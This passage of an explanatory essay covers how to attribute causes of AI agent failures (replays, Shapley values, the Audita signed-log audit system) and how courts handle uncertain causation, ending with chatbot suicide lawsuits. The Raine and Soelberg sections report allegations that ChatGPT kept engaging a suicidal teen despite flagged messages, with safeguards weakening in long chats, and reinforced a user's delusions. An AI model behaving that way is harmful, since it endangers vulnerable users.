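Restoring the run can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that Shah reports no measurement of how often replays match the original run. In their experiment, they saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then continued from five copies of each. The copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original continuation in nine of the 24 cases at a 5% tool failure rate and in 20 at a 20% rate. The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and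 including it made every copy match the original. An investigator should therefore compare a replay with the original run as well as with other replays.

### When it takes two mistakes

Redrawing one step at a time gives misleading results when a failure requires two mistakes. Suppose the stock spoils only if the agent chooses poor settings and then misses the warning at midnight, and last night the agent made both mistakes. If we redraw either step, the agent has a 30% chance of making that step's mistake, regardless of what happened at the other step.

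Redrawing only the midnight check leads to a loss 30% of the time, so the check's effect is 0.70. Redrawing the settings also redraws the check, so the loss recurs only 9% of the time and the settings' effect is 0.91. The two effects add up to 1.61, but redrawing both steps can't reduce the probability of a loss by more than 0.91.

Shah's second method uses the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how to divide the gains from cooperation. Let S be a set of steps that keep their recorded actions while we redraw all the others, and let v(S) be the probability of the bad outcome. We start with every step redrawn, then restore the recorded actions one step at a time and note how much each one raises the probability. A step's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

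φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(steps restored before i, and i) − v(steps restored before i)]

For the two mistakes, the probabilities are:

| Recorded actions kept | Probability of a loss |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 |
| Settings only | 0.30 |
| Midnight check only | 0.30 |
| Both | 1 |

If we restore the settings first, they add 0.21 and the midnight check adds 0.70. In the other order, the check adds 0.21 and the settings add 0.70. Each step's Shapley value is the average of 0.21 and 0.70, or 0.455, and the two values add up to 0.91. A third step that made no difference would get 0.

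These numbers match a synthetic test in which Shah's tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps that mattered and about 0 for a third. The estimates add up to 0.909 before rounding, and the true total is 0.91. The tool has to estimate the values because a run with 20 steps has about a million possible sets S. It samples random orders of the steps and pairs each with its reverse, which reduces the error for a given number of reruns.

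A Shapley value can also rely on combinations that make little sense. If we redraw the settings but keep the recorded midnight action, the agent may report a temperature of 9 °C in a store that is now at 3 °C. The more closely an agent's later actions depend on earlier ones, the more of these impossible runs the average includes.

### Several agents at once

When several agents act, each may be reacting to the others. Triantafyllou and colleagues discuss a version of the antidote example in which the assassin poisons the coffee only if the bodyguard has already added the antidote. Both act, and the man survives. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition makes the antidote a cause of his survival, because he would have died if the coffee had contained the poison but no antidote. But the assassin would not have added poison without the antidote.

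Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore propose a definition that includes the information each agent acted on, so that the test can account for how an agent would have responded. They compared the definitions on a card game with 12 player actions in total. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, at least two actions in most games violated one of their conditions for a sensible cause. Correcting this and a related problem changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a maximum total of between 50% and 112%, depending on the scoring method.

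They also found that an agent can reduce its responsibility score by repeating a mistake. An agent that switches the cooling off once has a degree of responsibility of 1. If it sends the same command three times, and any one would have been enough, an investigator would have to change all three to prevent the failure, so each command scores only 1/3. Their scoring methods remove this advantage.

One agent's action can affect the outcome directly and by changing what other agents do. Suppose a planning agent chooses a warm setting, and a second agent decides whether to start a backup compressor. The second agent starts the backup less often when it sees the warm setting, because it assumes that someone approved it. This invented table gives the probability of a loss for each combination:

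| | Second agent acts as if the setting were normal | Second agent acts as if the setting were warm |
|---|---|---|
| Normal setting | 4% | 6% |
| Warm setting | 12% | 20% |

The planning agent's choice raised the probability of a loss by 16 percentage points, from 4% to 20%. If we change the physical setting first and then the second agent's response, each accounts for 8 points. In the other order, the response accounts for 2 points and the physical setting for 14. The split depends on the order because a missing backup does more harm when the store is already warm. Averaging the two orders, as the Shapley value does, attributes 5 points to the second agent's response and 11 to the physical setting.

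The split shows the developers how much they could gain by having the second agent question unusual settings. It does not mean that the second agent deserves five-sixteenths of the blame, since its response may have been sensible given what it could see.

### When a person could have stepped in

People are often the last safeguard, so they are easy to blame. Suppose the agent sends so many false alarms that the manager ignores 70% of its warnings. He would ignore only 10% if false alarms were rare. Last night he ignored a real warning, and the stock spoiled. He would have saved it if he had responded.

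His decision passes the but-for test, with a PN of 1. The false alarms very probably pass it too. If having fewer of them never makes him less likely to respond, their PN is 1 − 0.10/0.70, or about 0.86. Someone who reads only last night's log will see a clear warning that the manager ignored, but will miss the evidence against the agent, which is in the logs from previous weeks.

The manager's blame also depends on what he could have known. If only one warning in 20 is real, he had reason to think that ignoring this one had a 5% chance of losing the stock, so his degree of blame is 0.05, even though his degree of responsibility is 1. These figures have to come from his past behaviour or that of other managers, since nobody can replay his decision with better alarms.

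### A record that every party can check

All these methods depend on an accurate log, but after an expensive failure, the company that kept the log may be the one facing the claim. Audita, Du and Chen's system for teams of AI agents, robots and human supervisors, therefore starts with the log.

In Audita, each participant signs its messages with a private digital key. Each message lists the earlier messages it responds to and its intended effect. The system regularly publishes a digital fingerprint of the latest messages, so anyone who has the fingerprint can detect later changes to them. In Du and Chen's simulations, falsified records did not lead Audita to blame an innocent party.

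After a failure, an investigator defines the outcome as a condition they can confirm from the record, such as a robot coming too close to a worker. Audita then checks whether each command's intended effect happened and contributed to the outcome. If the agent orders the cooling turned off after the stock has spoiled, the order fails this check.

Audita applies the modified Halpern–Pearl definition to the remaining commands and to required actions that nobody took. It assigns each cause a degree of responsibility, then reruns the incident without that cause and reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by a set amount. The final report lists each participant's duties, any breach of them, whether the breach contributed to the outcome, and how much harm followed. The report can therefore show that a participant breached a duty but that the breach did not contribute to the outcome.

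Du and Chen tested this on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems. A planner assigned the work, three solvers answered, one agent combined their answers and another checked the result. They measured a method's error by adding up the gaps between each agent's reported and true degrees of responsibility. For example, if two agents each had a true degree of 1/2 and a method gave one of them 1 and the other 0, the method's error would be 1.

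| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Language model reading the log | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita, given the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita, without the correct answers | 0.159 |

The language model did badly partly because it could name only one cause. In 138 of 145 failures, a solver's mistake and the combining agent's failure to do its duty were joint causes. However, Du and Chen calculated the true degrees of responsibility using Audita's definition, which puts Shapley values at a disadvantage because they measure something else. Even so, Shapley values had a lower error than Audita for the weakest of the three models tested.

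Audita made no errors on a set of simulated robot accidents whose structures were based on 42 public accident records. The most useful comparison used 300 accidents that were nobody's fault. Audita assigned no blame in any of them, but the language models named a culprit every time, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "none". Always naming a culprit is a serious weakness in a method for noisy environments, where some losses are just bad luck.

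The guarantees rest on three assumptions:

- **Investigators can rerun the system exactly.** With a hosted model, they get only a statistical estimate.
- **The participants influence one another only through recorded messages.** When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination off the record, Audita missed some of the responsibility but did not shift it to anyone else.
- **Nobody steals a signing key.** Otherwise a signature would not show who sent the message.

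The first assumption matters most for today's agents. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun, a simplified version of Audita identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases and the right step in 32.1%, about as well as an ordinary language model given the log. Exact calculation also becomes slow, taking about a second for eight candidate causes.

The verdict on who was at fault also depends on the duties that someone registered beforehand. When Du and Chen changed the duties but not the causes, the verdict changed in 69.8% of cases. A company that writes its own agent's duties could therefore clear the agent in advance by requiring very little of it.

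### Scores and shares

Shapley values divide up a total, unlike degrees of responsibility, which can look similar. In the example with two mistakes, correcting either one would have saved the stock, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1, but a Shapley value of 0.455.

The Shapley values add up to the whole change in probability, v(all) − v(none), because every order starts with all steps redrawn and ends with all recorded actions restored. The total in the example is 0.91 rather than 1 because the loss would have happened 9% of the time even with both steps redrawn. Degrees of responsibility have no fixed total, as in the 6–5 vote, because several events can each have been enough to change the result.

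Suppose one company supplied the agent that chose the settings, another supplied the midnight check, and they agree to divide a €100,000 loss according to its causes. If they used Shapley values, each would pay €45,500, and the remaining €9,000 would account for the chance that the loss would have happened anyway. If they used degrees of responsibility, they would pay €200,000 in total. But the degree of responsibility is more useful to an engineer who wants to know whether fixing the midnight check would have been enough. The check's Shapley value of 0.455 suggests that fixing it would have solved only about half the problem, when it would have saved the stock.

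Shapley shares also depend on how the log divides events into steps. If redrawn steps almost never go wrong, two necessary mistakes get about one half each. But if the log records the first company's mistake as two steps, both necessary, each of the three steps gets about one third, so that company's share rises to about two thirds, while its degree of responsibility stays at 1. Anyone using Shapley values to divide a bill should therefore treat each company, rather than each log entry, as one contributor.

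## How do courts decide when the cause is uncertain?

If the owner of the cold store sues the agent's vendor, the court has to reach a verdict even when the log, the replays and the loss rates leave the cause in doubt. The vendor then wins, because the owner has to prove the claim. Judges have struggled with this problem for decades, mostly in cases about disease, and have relaxed the ordinary rules in some of them.

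### Factual cause and legal cause

Most legal systems divide causation into two stages, as Minnerop and Otto explain in *Climate Change and Causation* (2020). The court first decides whether the conduct was in fact a cause of the harm, and then whether the connection is close enough to justify liability. Suppose an AI agent's mistake means that a driver has to fetch replacement stock the next morning, and he crashes while doing so. The mistake is a factual cause of the crash because he would not otherwise have been on the road, but a court would almost certainly call it too remote to be a legal cause. English courts decide whether a cause is too remote mainly by asking whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen that kind of harm. American courts call the same limit proximate cause.

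Noise mostly affects the factual stage. Courts in England and the United States normally apply the but-for test there, and courts in civil-law countries such as Germany apply the similar *conditio sine qua non* ("condition without which not"). Both tests concern the defendant's wrongful conduct, so the baseline is what would have happened if the same defendant had behaved properly. The cold store's 2% is the right figure only if a careful company would have used the standard controller, as we assume here.

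The claimant must prove causation on the balance of probabilities in England, and by a preponderance of the evidence in the United States. Lawyers usually take both phrases to mean a probability above 50%. In Germany, the judge must be more firmly convinced.

A court that finds a cause more likely than not treats it as certain and awards full damages. In the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), Lord Brown called this "rough justice". For example, a worker who loses a finger gets full compensation if there was a 60% chance that he would have worn protective gloves had his employer supplied them, but nothing if the chance was 40%.

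The but-for test gives the wrong answer on nights like Monday, when the agent's mistake and a power failure were each enough to spoil the stock. Many American courts have dealt with such cases by asking whether the conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. The Minnesota Supreme Court accepted a version of this test in a 1920 case about two fires that merged before destroying a man's property, so a railway could not avoid liability by blaming the other fire. California juries still decide whether conduct was a substantial factor, meaning that a reasonable person would consider it to have contributed to the harm and that its role was more than remote or trivial.

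Courts have no agreed threshold for "substantial", so the test is hard to apply consistently. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many US courts, dropped the phrase "substantial factor" from its most recent summary. It returned to the but-for test, with a separate rule for causes that were each sufficient, which gives much the same results as NESS. Neither test helps when facts are missing. On Monday the owner knows what the agent and the power supply did, but after an ordinary loss nobody knows whether the standard controller would have saved the stock.

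### When the risk more than doubles

The Lipitor claimants had to prove what American courts call general causation (that the drug can cause the disease) and specific causation (that it caused theirs). *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), written for American judges, explains that epidemiologists mostly study general causation. A claimant with no direct evidence about their own case may have only the relative risk, p1/p0, to offer as proof of specific causation.

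Some US courts accept epidemiological evidence if the relative risk is above 2. The best-known example is *Merrell Dow v. Havner*, which the Supreme Court of Texas decided in 1997. Parents blamed the drug Bendectin for their child's limb defect. The judges saw a rational link between a more than doubled risk and the more-likely-than-not standard, but added that 2.0 was not "a litmus test" and that the quality of the studies also mattered. In 2001, a federal court in New York also required a relative risk above 2, according to Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a list of rulings on a litigator's blog.

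The threshold follows from the attributable fraction:

1 − p0/p1 = 1 − 1/(relative risk)

This fraction is above one half exactly when the relative risk is above 2. The cold store's relative risk is 2.5. If the agent had lost stock on 3% of nights instead of 5%, the relative risk would be 1.5 and the fraction would be 0.33.

Even then, causation may still be probable, because the fraction is only a lower bound on the probability of necessity (PN). Over 10,000 nights, an agent with a 3% loss rate would lose 300 batches and the standard controller 200. If the agent never saves a batch that the standard controller would have lost, it caused 100 of its 300 losses, or one third. If it saves 100 such batches, it caused 200 of its 300 losses, or two thirds.

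The threshold can also mislead when an exposure makes a disease appear sooner, as with Greenland and Robins's soldiers. The American judges' manual and the American Law Institute both warn about this. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) disputes the warning, on the grounds that epidemiologists can calculate the relative risk separately for each period after exposure. This would reveal an early surge of cases, but the rates still would not show how many cases the exposure had brought forward.

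A ratio above 2 can also be weak evidence. In *Sienkiewicz*, Lord Phillips called a ratio just over 2 "a tenuous basis" for finding the real cause, partly because the data may be unreliable. For example, ten losses in 200 nights under the agent and four in 200 under the standard controller give a ratio of 2.5, but they are consistent with any ratio from about 0.8 to 7.8.

### Paying for a lost chance

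In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a 13-year-old boy fell from a tree and an English hospital missed his hip injury for five days. He developed a permanent disability. The trial judge found a 75% chance that prompt treatment would have made no difference, and awarded damages for the lost 25% chance of avoiding the disability. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, overturned the award. It reasoned that when the boy arrived at the hospital, he either had enough intact blood vessels to avoid the disability or did not. He probably did not, so in the court's view the delay had not deprived him of a chance to avoid it.

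English courts compensate some lost chances, including, in 1911, a woman's missed chance in a beauty contest. But in 2005 the House of Lords refused to extend such compensation to medical negligence in general, a result that the House's *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006) describes as narrow.

Several American states are more generous and allow damages for a lost chance of survival. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), the Supreme Court of Washington allowed a claim over a late cancer diagnosis that had cut a man's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died even with a prompt diagnosis, so his family would have received nothing under the ordinary rule. Massachusetts adopted the approach for medical malpractice in 2008, in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum*. Courts there subtract the patient's chance after the negligence from the chance before it, and award that percentage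 of full damages.

This formula pays too little if only people who suffer the harm can claim. Of 100 patients like Mr Herskovits, 61 would die with a prompt diagnosis and 75 with a late one, so the delay causes at least 14 deaths. Paying each of the 75 families 14% of full damages equals full damages for only 10.5 deaths. To equal full damages for 14 deaths, each family would have to receive 14/75, or about 19%, which is the attributable fraction.

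The shortfall is very large when the outcome is rare. The agent cuts the stock's chance of surviving the night from 98% to 95%, so the owner would receive 3% of the value of each lost batch. Over 10,000 nights, about 500 batches would be lost and the owner would receive the value of 15, although the agent caused at least 300 of the losses.

### Paying for a material increase in risk

British courts have gone further for some industrial diseases. Mr McGhee, a Scottish brick worker, developed dermatitis after his employer failed to provide showers and he had to cycle home covered in dust. Doctors agreed that washing would have reduced the risk but could not say by how much. In 1973 the House of Lords held the employer liable because it had materially increased the risk.

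Lord Salmon, one of the judges in that case, defended the result by arguing that the ordinary test made no sense. Under that test, he said, an employer who raised the risk of dermatitis from 52% to 90% would not be liable, while one who raised it from 48% to 60% would be. But he was comparing the risk without negligence to 50%, as if nobody yet knew whether the worker would fall ill. Once the worker has fallen ill, the fractions of the risk attributable to negligence are 42% and 20%. Both are below 50%, so neither employer would be liable under the doubling test.

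The leading case is *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), about mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that asbestos causes decades after exposure. The victims had each worked for several employers who wrongly exposed them to asbestos. Doctors could not tell which employer's fibres had started the cancer, so under the but-for test every employer could blame the others. The Lords allowed the claims against any employer who had materially increased the risk. Lord Bingham accepted that this might be unjust to an employer who had done no harm, but thought it worse to leave the victims without compensation.

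In *Barker* the Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months, because many employers had gone out of business and victims would have lost part of their compensation. Under the Compensation Act 2006, any liable employer must pay the full amount, though it can seek contributions from the others.

*Sienkiewicz* shows how small an increase in risk can lead to full liability under these rules. Enid Costello, who had worked in the office of a steel drum factory, died of mesothelioma. The trial judge found that asbestos at the factory had raised her risk from 24 to 28.39 cases per million, 18% above the risk from ordinary air. The attributable fraction is about 15%. Her family would have received nothing under the doubling test and about 15% of the damages under *Barker*. The UK Supreme Court upheld the employer's liability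 for all the damages.

The cold store's owner could not rely on this exception. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a premature baby went blind after hospital staff gave him too much oxygen, but four other conditions could also have caused the blindness, and the Lords refused to presume that the oxygen had. *Fairchild* did not overrule that decision, so the exception applies only if the possible causes work in the same or a similar way. An agent's poor settings and a worn compressor probably don't work in similar ways. Lord Brown also warned judges against creating more exceptions, writing that "the law tampers with the 'but for' test of causation at its peril".

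### Two hunters and 200 drug companies

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters in California carelessly fired towards a third man, and a shot hit him in the eye. Each hunter had a 50% chance of having fired it, so the victim could not prove that either one probably had. The Supreme Court of California shifted the burden of proof to the hunters, and since neither could clear himself, each was liable for the full damages.

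The same court faced a harder version of the problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell developed a tumour that she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, and after so many years nobody could tell whose pills her mother had taken. The court reasoned that simply shifting the burden of proof would be unfair, because the five companies in the appeal might all be innocent.

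Instead, the court introduced market-share liability. If the claimant sues companies that together sold a substantial share of the drug, each pays a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proves it could not have made the pills in question. One company had already proved this by showing that it started making DES only after Sindell was born. A company with 10% of the market would probably have supplied the pills in about 100 of 1,000 such cases, so paying 10% of the damages in all 1,000 roughly covers the harm it did.

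In his dissent in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, Justice Richardson objected that claimants could now win damages from companies without showing that any of them had probably caused the injury. The majority's approach works for a product like DES, because the pills were interchangeable and every possible source of the injury was a manufacturer. It would not help a court divide a loss between an agent and a heatwave. Callahan and Mankin note that some jurisdictions have restricted market-share claims.

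### The bill for 10,000 nights

Suppose the vendor was at fault, the agent never rescues stock and the loss rates are the only evidence. The table shows how many lost batches the vendor would pay for over 10,000 nights. The row for increased risk applies the *Fairchild* principle with full damages, although English courts would not extend it to this case.

| | 5% against 2% | 3% against 2% |
|---|---|---|
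| Batches lost under the agent | 500 | 300 |
| Excess losses | 300 | 100 |
| Paid for under the all-or-nothing rule | 500 | 0 |
| Paid for if increasing the risk is enough | 500 | 300 |
| Paid for under proportional liability | 300 | 100 |

Under proportional liability, the vendor pays the attributable fraction of every loss, which is 60% of the loss on each of 500 batches or one third of the loss on each of 300. Only this rule makes the vendor's total payment equal the harm the agent caused.

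In 1985, the economist Steven Shavell showed that an all-or-nothing threshold can make a company's expected bill higher or lower than the harm it causes, leading it to take too much or too little care. Proportional liability makes the expected bill match the harm.

Suppose each batch is worth €10,000. Improving the agent from a 5% loss rate to 4% prevents €1 million of losses over 10,000 nights. But it saves the vendor €5 million under the all-or-nothing rule, because at 4% exactly half the losses are excess, so the agent is no longer more likely than not to have caused any given loss. Improving it from 4% to 2% prevents another €2 million of losses and saves the vendor nothing. Under proportional liability, the vendor's savings equal the losses prevented. Overpayment matters less when a vendor can avoid liability by taking reasonable care, but the all-or-nothing rule still gives the vendor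 no incentive to reduce the loss rate below 4%.

A regulator could fill that gap. Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014) quotes Judge Jack Weinstein's observation that an agency may restrict a toxic substance even if the probability that it causes harm is very low, while a court hearing an injury claim requires a probability above 50%.

Nearly every proportional award is wrong. If 5% of batches are lost with the agent and 2% would be lost without it, owners whose 300 batches the agent ruined get only 60% of their loss, and owners who would have lost the other 200 anyway get 60% of a loss that the agent did not cause. These errors add up to the value of 240 batches, compared with 200 under the all-or-nothing rule, which is a reason to keep the threshold for anyone who cares most about getting individual verdicts right. However, the threshold's errors all favour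 the same side. At 5% against 2%, all 200 favour the owners, and at 3% against 2%, all 100 favour the vendor. Under proportional liability, the overpayments and underpayments cancel out.

Proportional liability would also encourage claims in which the defendant's conduct raised the risk only slightly, and the legal costs could easily exceed the awards. Every award would depend on the exact value of p0/p1, so the parties would fight over whether to use the rates for all nights, for humid nights or for nights without a power dip. Under the all-or-nothing rule, that dispute matters only when it moves the probability across 50%. Proportional liability makes most sense for a vendor that faces many similar claims, because the total it pays can be about right even though the individual awards are not.

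### Can a rate alone win a case?

In *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that mathematical chances somewhat favouring a claim could not replace "actual belief" that it was true. At about 1 a.m. one night in 1941, a bus had forced a woman's car to swerve into a parked one in Winthrop, Massachusetts. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". Rapid Transit had the only licence to run a bus line on that street, and its timetable showed a bus leaving nearby at 12:45. The court ruled that this evidence was not enough to go to a jury, because a private or chartered bus could have been there.

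Lawyers and philosophers discuss a puzzle in which a blue bus company runs 80% of the buses in a town and a woman knows only that a bus hit her. Many people feel that she should lose a lawsuit against the company, even though it was probably responsible. In a 1992 experiment by the psychologist Gary Wells, people were much more willing to hold the company liable on the word of a witness who was right 80% of the time than on its 80% share of the buses, although they thought it equally likely to be responsible in both cases.

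The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave another example in 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 have paid. If the organiser sues one spectator at random, there is a 50.1% chance that this person did not pay. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the organiser could sue all 1,000, win every case and collect 1,000 ticket prices for 501 unpaid tickets. The rule likewise makes the vendor pay for 500 batches after ruining 300.

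One explanation of why rates seem inadequate is Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1986 argument that evidence against a particular defendant should have a causal link to what that defendant did. A witness reports a blue bus because the bus was blue, but the company's share of the town's buses would be the same whoever hit the victim. In a related 2012 argument, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher pointed out that a court relying on statistical evidence gives spectators no reason to pay, since the evidence against them is the same whether they pay or sneak in.

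The judges in *Sienkiewicz* also disagreed about statistics, though they could decide the case without settling the question. Lord Rodger held that rates could prove only that a defendant had *probably* injured the claimant, not that it had *actually* done so, and wanted further evidence about the individual. Lord Mance thought that the law "should not treat people and even companies as statistics". Lady Hale rejected the doubling test but doubted that judges' hunches about human behaviour were any better than well-researched statistics. Lord Dyson thought that sufficiently strong statistics could, in principle, be enough.

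Lord Dyson's position is the most convincing. All evidence depends on rates to some extent: a court trusts a witness or a fingerprint because such evidence is usually right. Refusing to act on a rate is also a decision, and if 80% of unidentified buses are blue, dismissing every claim against the blue bus company gets four out of five wrong. The better objection is that the rate may be a bad one. Lord Phillips made this point about a similar puzzle with taxis, where the firms' accident records and their care in choosing drivers would be more informative than the number of taxis each owned.

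The cold store's 5% is better evidence than a company's share of the buses, because it measures how this agent performs and would fall if the vendor improved the agent. That resolves much of the worry about incentives, but not Thomson's objection, because the rate is the same for a batch the agent ruined and for one that would have been ruined anyway.

The owner can partly answer that objection with the log. If it shows there was no power dip, PN rises from 0.60 to 0.72, and the court has a fact about that particular night. But 0.72 is also a rate, for a narrower group of nights. A judge who accepts 0.72 but rejects 0.60 must explain how narrow the group has to be.

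## How is AI liability law handling causation?

The most closely watched lawsuits over AI concern people who died after long conversations with a chatbot. Their families have written records of the chatbot's output, but nobody has figures comparable to the cold store's 5% and 2%. The rulings so far have mostly dealt with procedure, so the causal claims in these cases are still allegations.

### Raine v OpenAI

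Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They alleged that the chatbot had isolated him from his loved ones, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

The family's *First Amended Complaint* is more specific. OpenAI's guidelines originally required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of self-harm. The family alleges that OpenAI replaced that rule in May 2024 with an instruction to offer support and crisis resources but not to "change or quit the conversation". Adam's use then rose from under an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March 2025. OpenAI's software allegedly flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without ending a conversation or alerting anyone.

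The family claims that the design, the lack of warnings and OpenAI's negligence were each "a substantial factor" in his death. Under California's standard jury instruction, conduct is normally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. The jury will therefore need to consider what would have happened otherwise, and the alternative differs by claim. For the design claim, the alternative is a ChatGPT that still refused to discuss self-harm or ended the conversation. For the warning claim, it is the same ChatGPT with better-informed parents, who the family says could then have monitored or prevented his use. A jury could accept one claim and reject the other.

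The family also cites OpenAI's test results. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, apparently scored 100% on single questions about self-harm instructions but 73.5% in longer conversations. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. This is fairly good evidence of a defect, but it doesn't show that a working safeguard would have saved Adam.

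### How OpenAI disputes the cause

According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI's November 2025 reply called the death a tragedy but said that it was "not caused by ChatGPT". The company pointed out that Adam had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. According to Carrier Management (2025), OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources and trusted people, and that he had described reaching out to people who ignored him.

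Earlier risk factors matter because they raise p0, the probability of the outcome without the chatbot's conduct. But how much they help OpenAI depends on how a chatbot affects risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that heavy use adds 5 suicides a year per 100,000 users. The attributable fraction is then one half for people whose risk would otherwise be 5 in 100,000, but 5/105, or about 5%, for people whose risk would otherwise be 100 in 100,000. If heavy use instead doubles everyone's risk, the fraction is one half for both groups. If chatbots mainly harm people who are already vulnerable, a history of suicidal thoughts makes it more likely that the chatbot contributed.

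The referrals are relevant too, but they don't show that the other messages were harmless, because some messages may have lowered the risk while others raised it. The stricter ChatGPT that the family uses as its baseline might also have referred Adam to help many times, so the number of referrals may not distinguish it from the version he used.

OpenAI's third argument is misuse. The company attributes the harm "directly and proximately, in whole or in part" to Adam's unauthorised or improper use of ChatGPT, in wording quoted by PC Gamer. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act. Misuse is mainly an argument about responsibility, because a user can break the terms of service and still have died because of how the chatbot responded. OpenAI also expressed doubt in its filing about whether anyone can attribute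 the death to a "cause" at all, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*.

The two sides also disagree about which parts of the record matter. OpenAI objects in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed. Either a few alarming messages or a count of referrals could give a jury the wrong impression of a conversation lasting months.

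### One conversation, two deaths

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Both estates sued OpenAI in December. Adams's estate, which also sued Microsoft, alleges that ChatGPT intensified her son's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). Soelberg's estate explicitly claims but-for causation, alleging that the deaths would not have happened without his "relationship" with ChatGPT.

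OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss or pause the Soelberg case because the Adams case was already under way in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused Soelberg's suicide, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He added that the company might have known about one risk and not the other.

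Seeborg's distinction between the two deaths is sound, though he did not find that ChatGPT caused either. A man might have died by suicide anyway but attacked his mother only because of a delusion that a chatbot had reinforced. The chatbot would then be a but-for cause of her death but not of his. OpenAI can also argue that Soelberg misused its product, but it would be hard to argue that his mother did, since the conversations were his.

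### What judges have left undecided

In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re Petition for Coordination* (2026) coordinated 12 California cases, including Raine and the Adams case, and paused challenges to the pleadings, in which a defendant argues that a claim fails even if the alleged facts are true. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that by August the cases had reached the stage of choosing lead lawyers for the plaintiffs. According to a legal commentary published by Mondaq, the court in Raine had not resolved duty, defect or causation.

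An earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, came closer to a decision. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a family's design and warning claims against the maker of another chatbot go ahead, but left open whether the chatbot was a "product". The case then settled, and each such settlement postpones a ruling on causation. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, predicts that such negligence and wrongful death claims will probably be decided on causation and depend heavily on the facts.

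In another case, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her claim, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. These arguments about foreseeability and duty could end the case before a jury considers whether the shooting would have happened without ChatGPT.

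In March 2026 a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed addictive features that harmed young users, which suggests that juries can accept causation for gradual psychological harm. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that the court declined to apply product liability law to the platforms. Chatbot cases differ because the alleged harm often includes a death, but it is similarly hard to separate the product's influence from everything else in a young person's life.

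Governments may be able to avoid the problem of proving causation. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly alleging that it had made unfounded claims about safety. A state suing over deceptive claims usually doesn't have to prove that the deception caused a particular death, so it could win without helping the families prove causation.

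### Why suicide is a hard case

Suicide usually has several contributing causes, such as illness, isolation and a recent crisis, and some of these causes also lead people to confide in a chatbot. Because distress is then a confounder, heavy users could have a higher suicide rate than other people even if chatbots had no effect or helped.

Suicide is also rare, at about 14 deaths a year per 100,000 people in the United States. The lawyers who asked San Francisco Superior Court to coordinate the cases said ChatGPT had 67.7 million weekly American users in August 2025. At the national rate, about 9,500 people in a group that size would die by suicide in a year if ChatGPT had no effect. Some of them would have discussed suicide with ChatGPT beforehand, so the existence of such conversations is weak evidence of an effect.

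By the sample-size formula used earlier for the cold store, a randomized trial would need about 168,000 people in each group, followed for a year, to detect a doubling of the national suicide rate. It would need nearly 12 million in each to detect a 10% increase. Nobody could ethically assign people to a chatbot design suspected of encouraging suicide, so p1 and p0 will have to come from observational data.

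The transcripts partly make up for the missing rates because they show what the chatbot wrote and how the user replied. Engineers could give the same messages to a version of the chatbot with stricter rules and measure how often it ended the conversation. But they can't test how the user would have responded, just as they couldn't with the cold store manager.

In chatbot suicide cases, a human decision also comes between the conversation and the death. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court held that a negligent defendant is liable for a suicide if the negligence produced an impulse the person could not control, but not if the person could have controlled it. If judges apply that rule to chatbots, families bringing negligence claims will need evidence about the person's state of mind as well as about the software.

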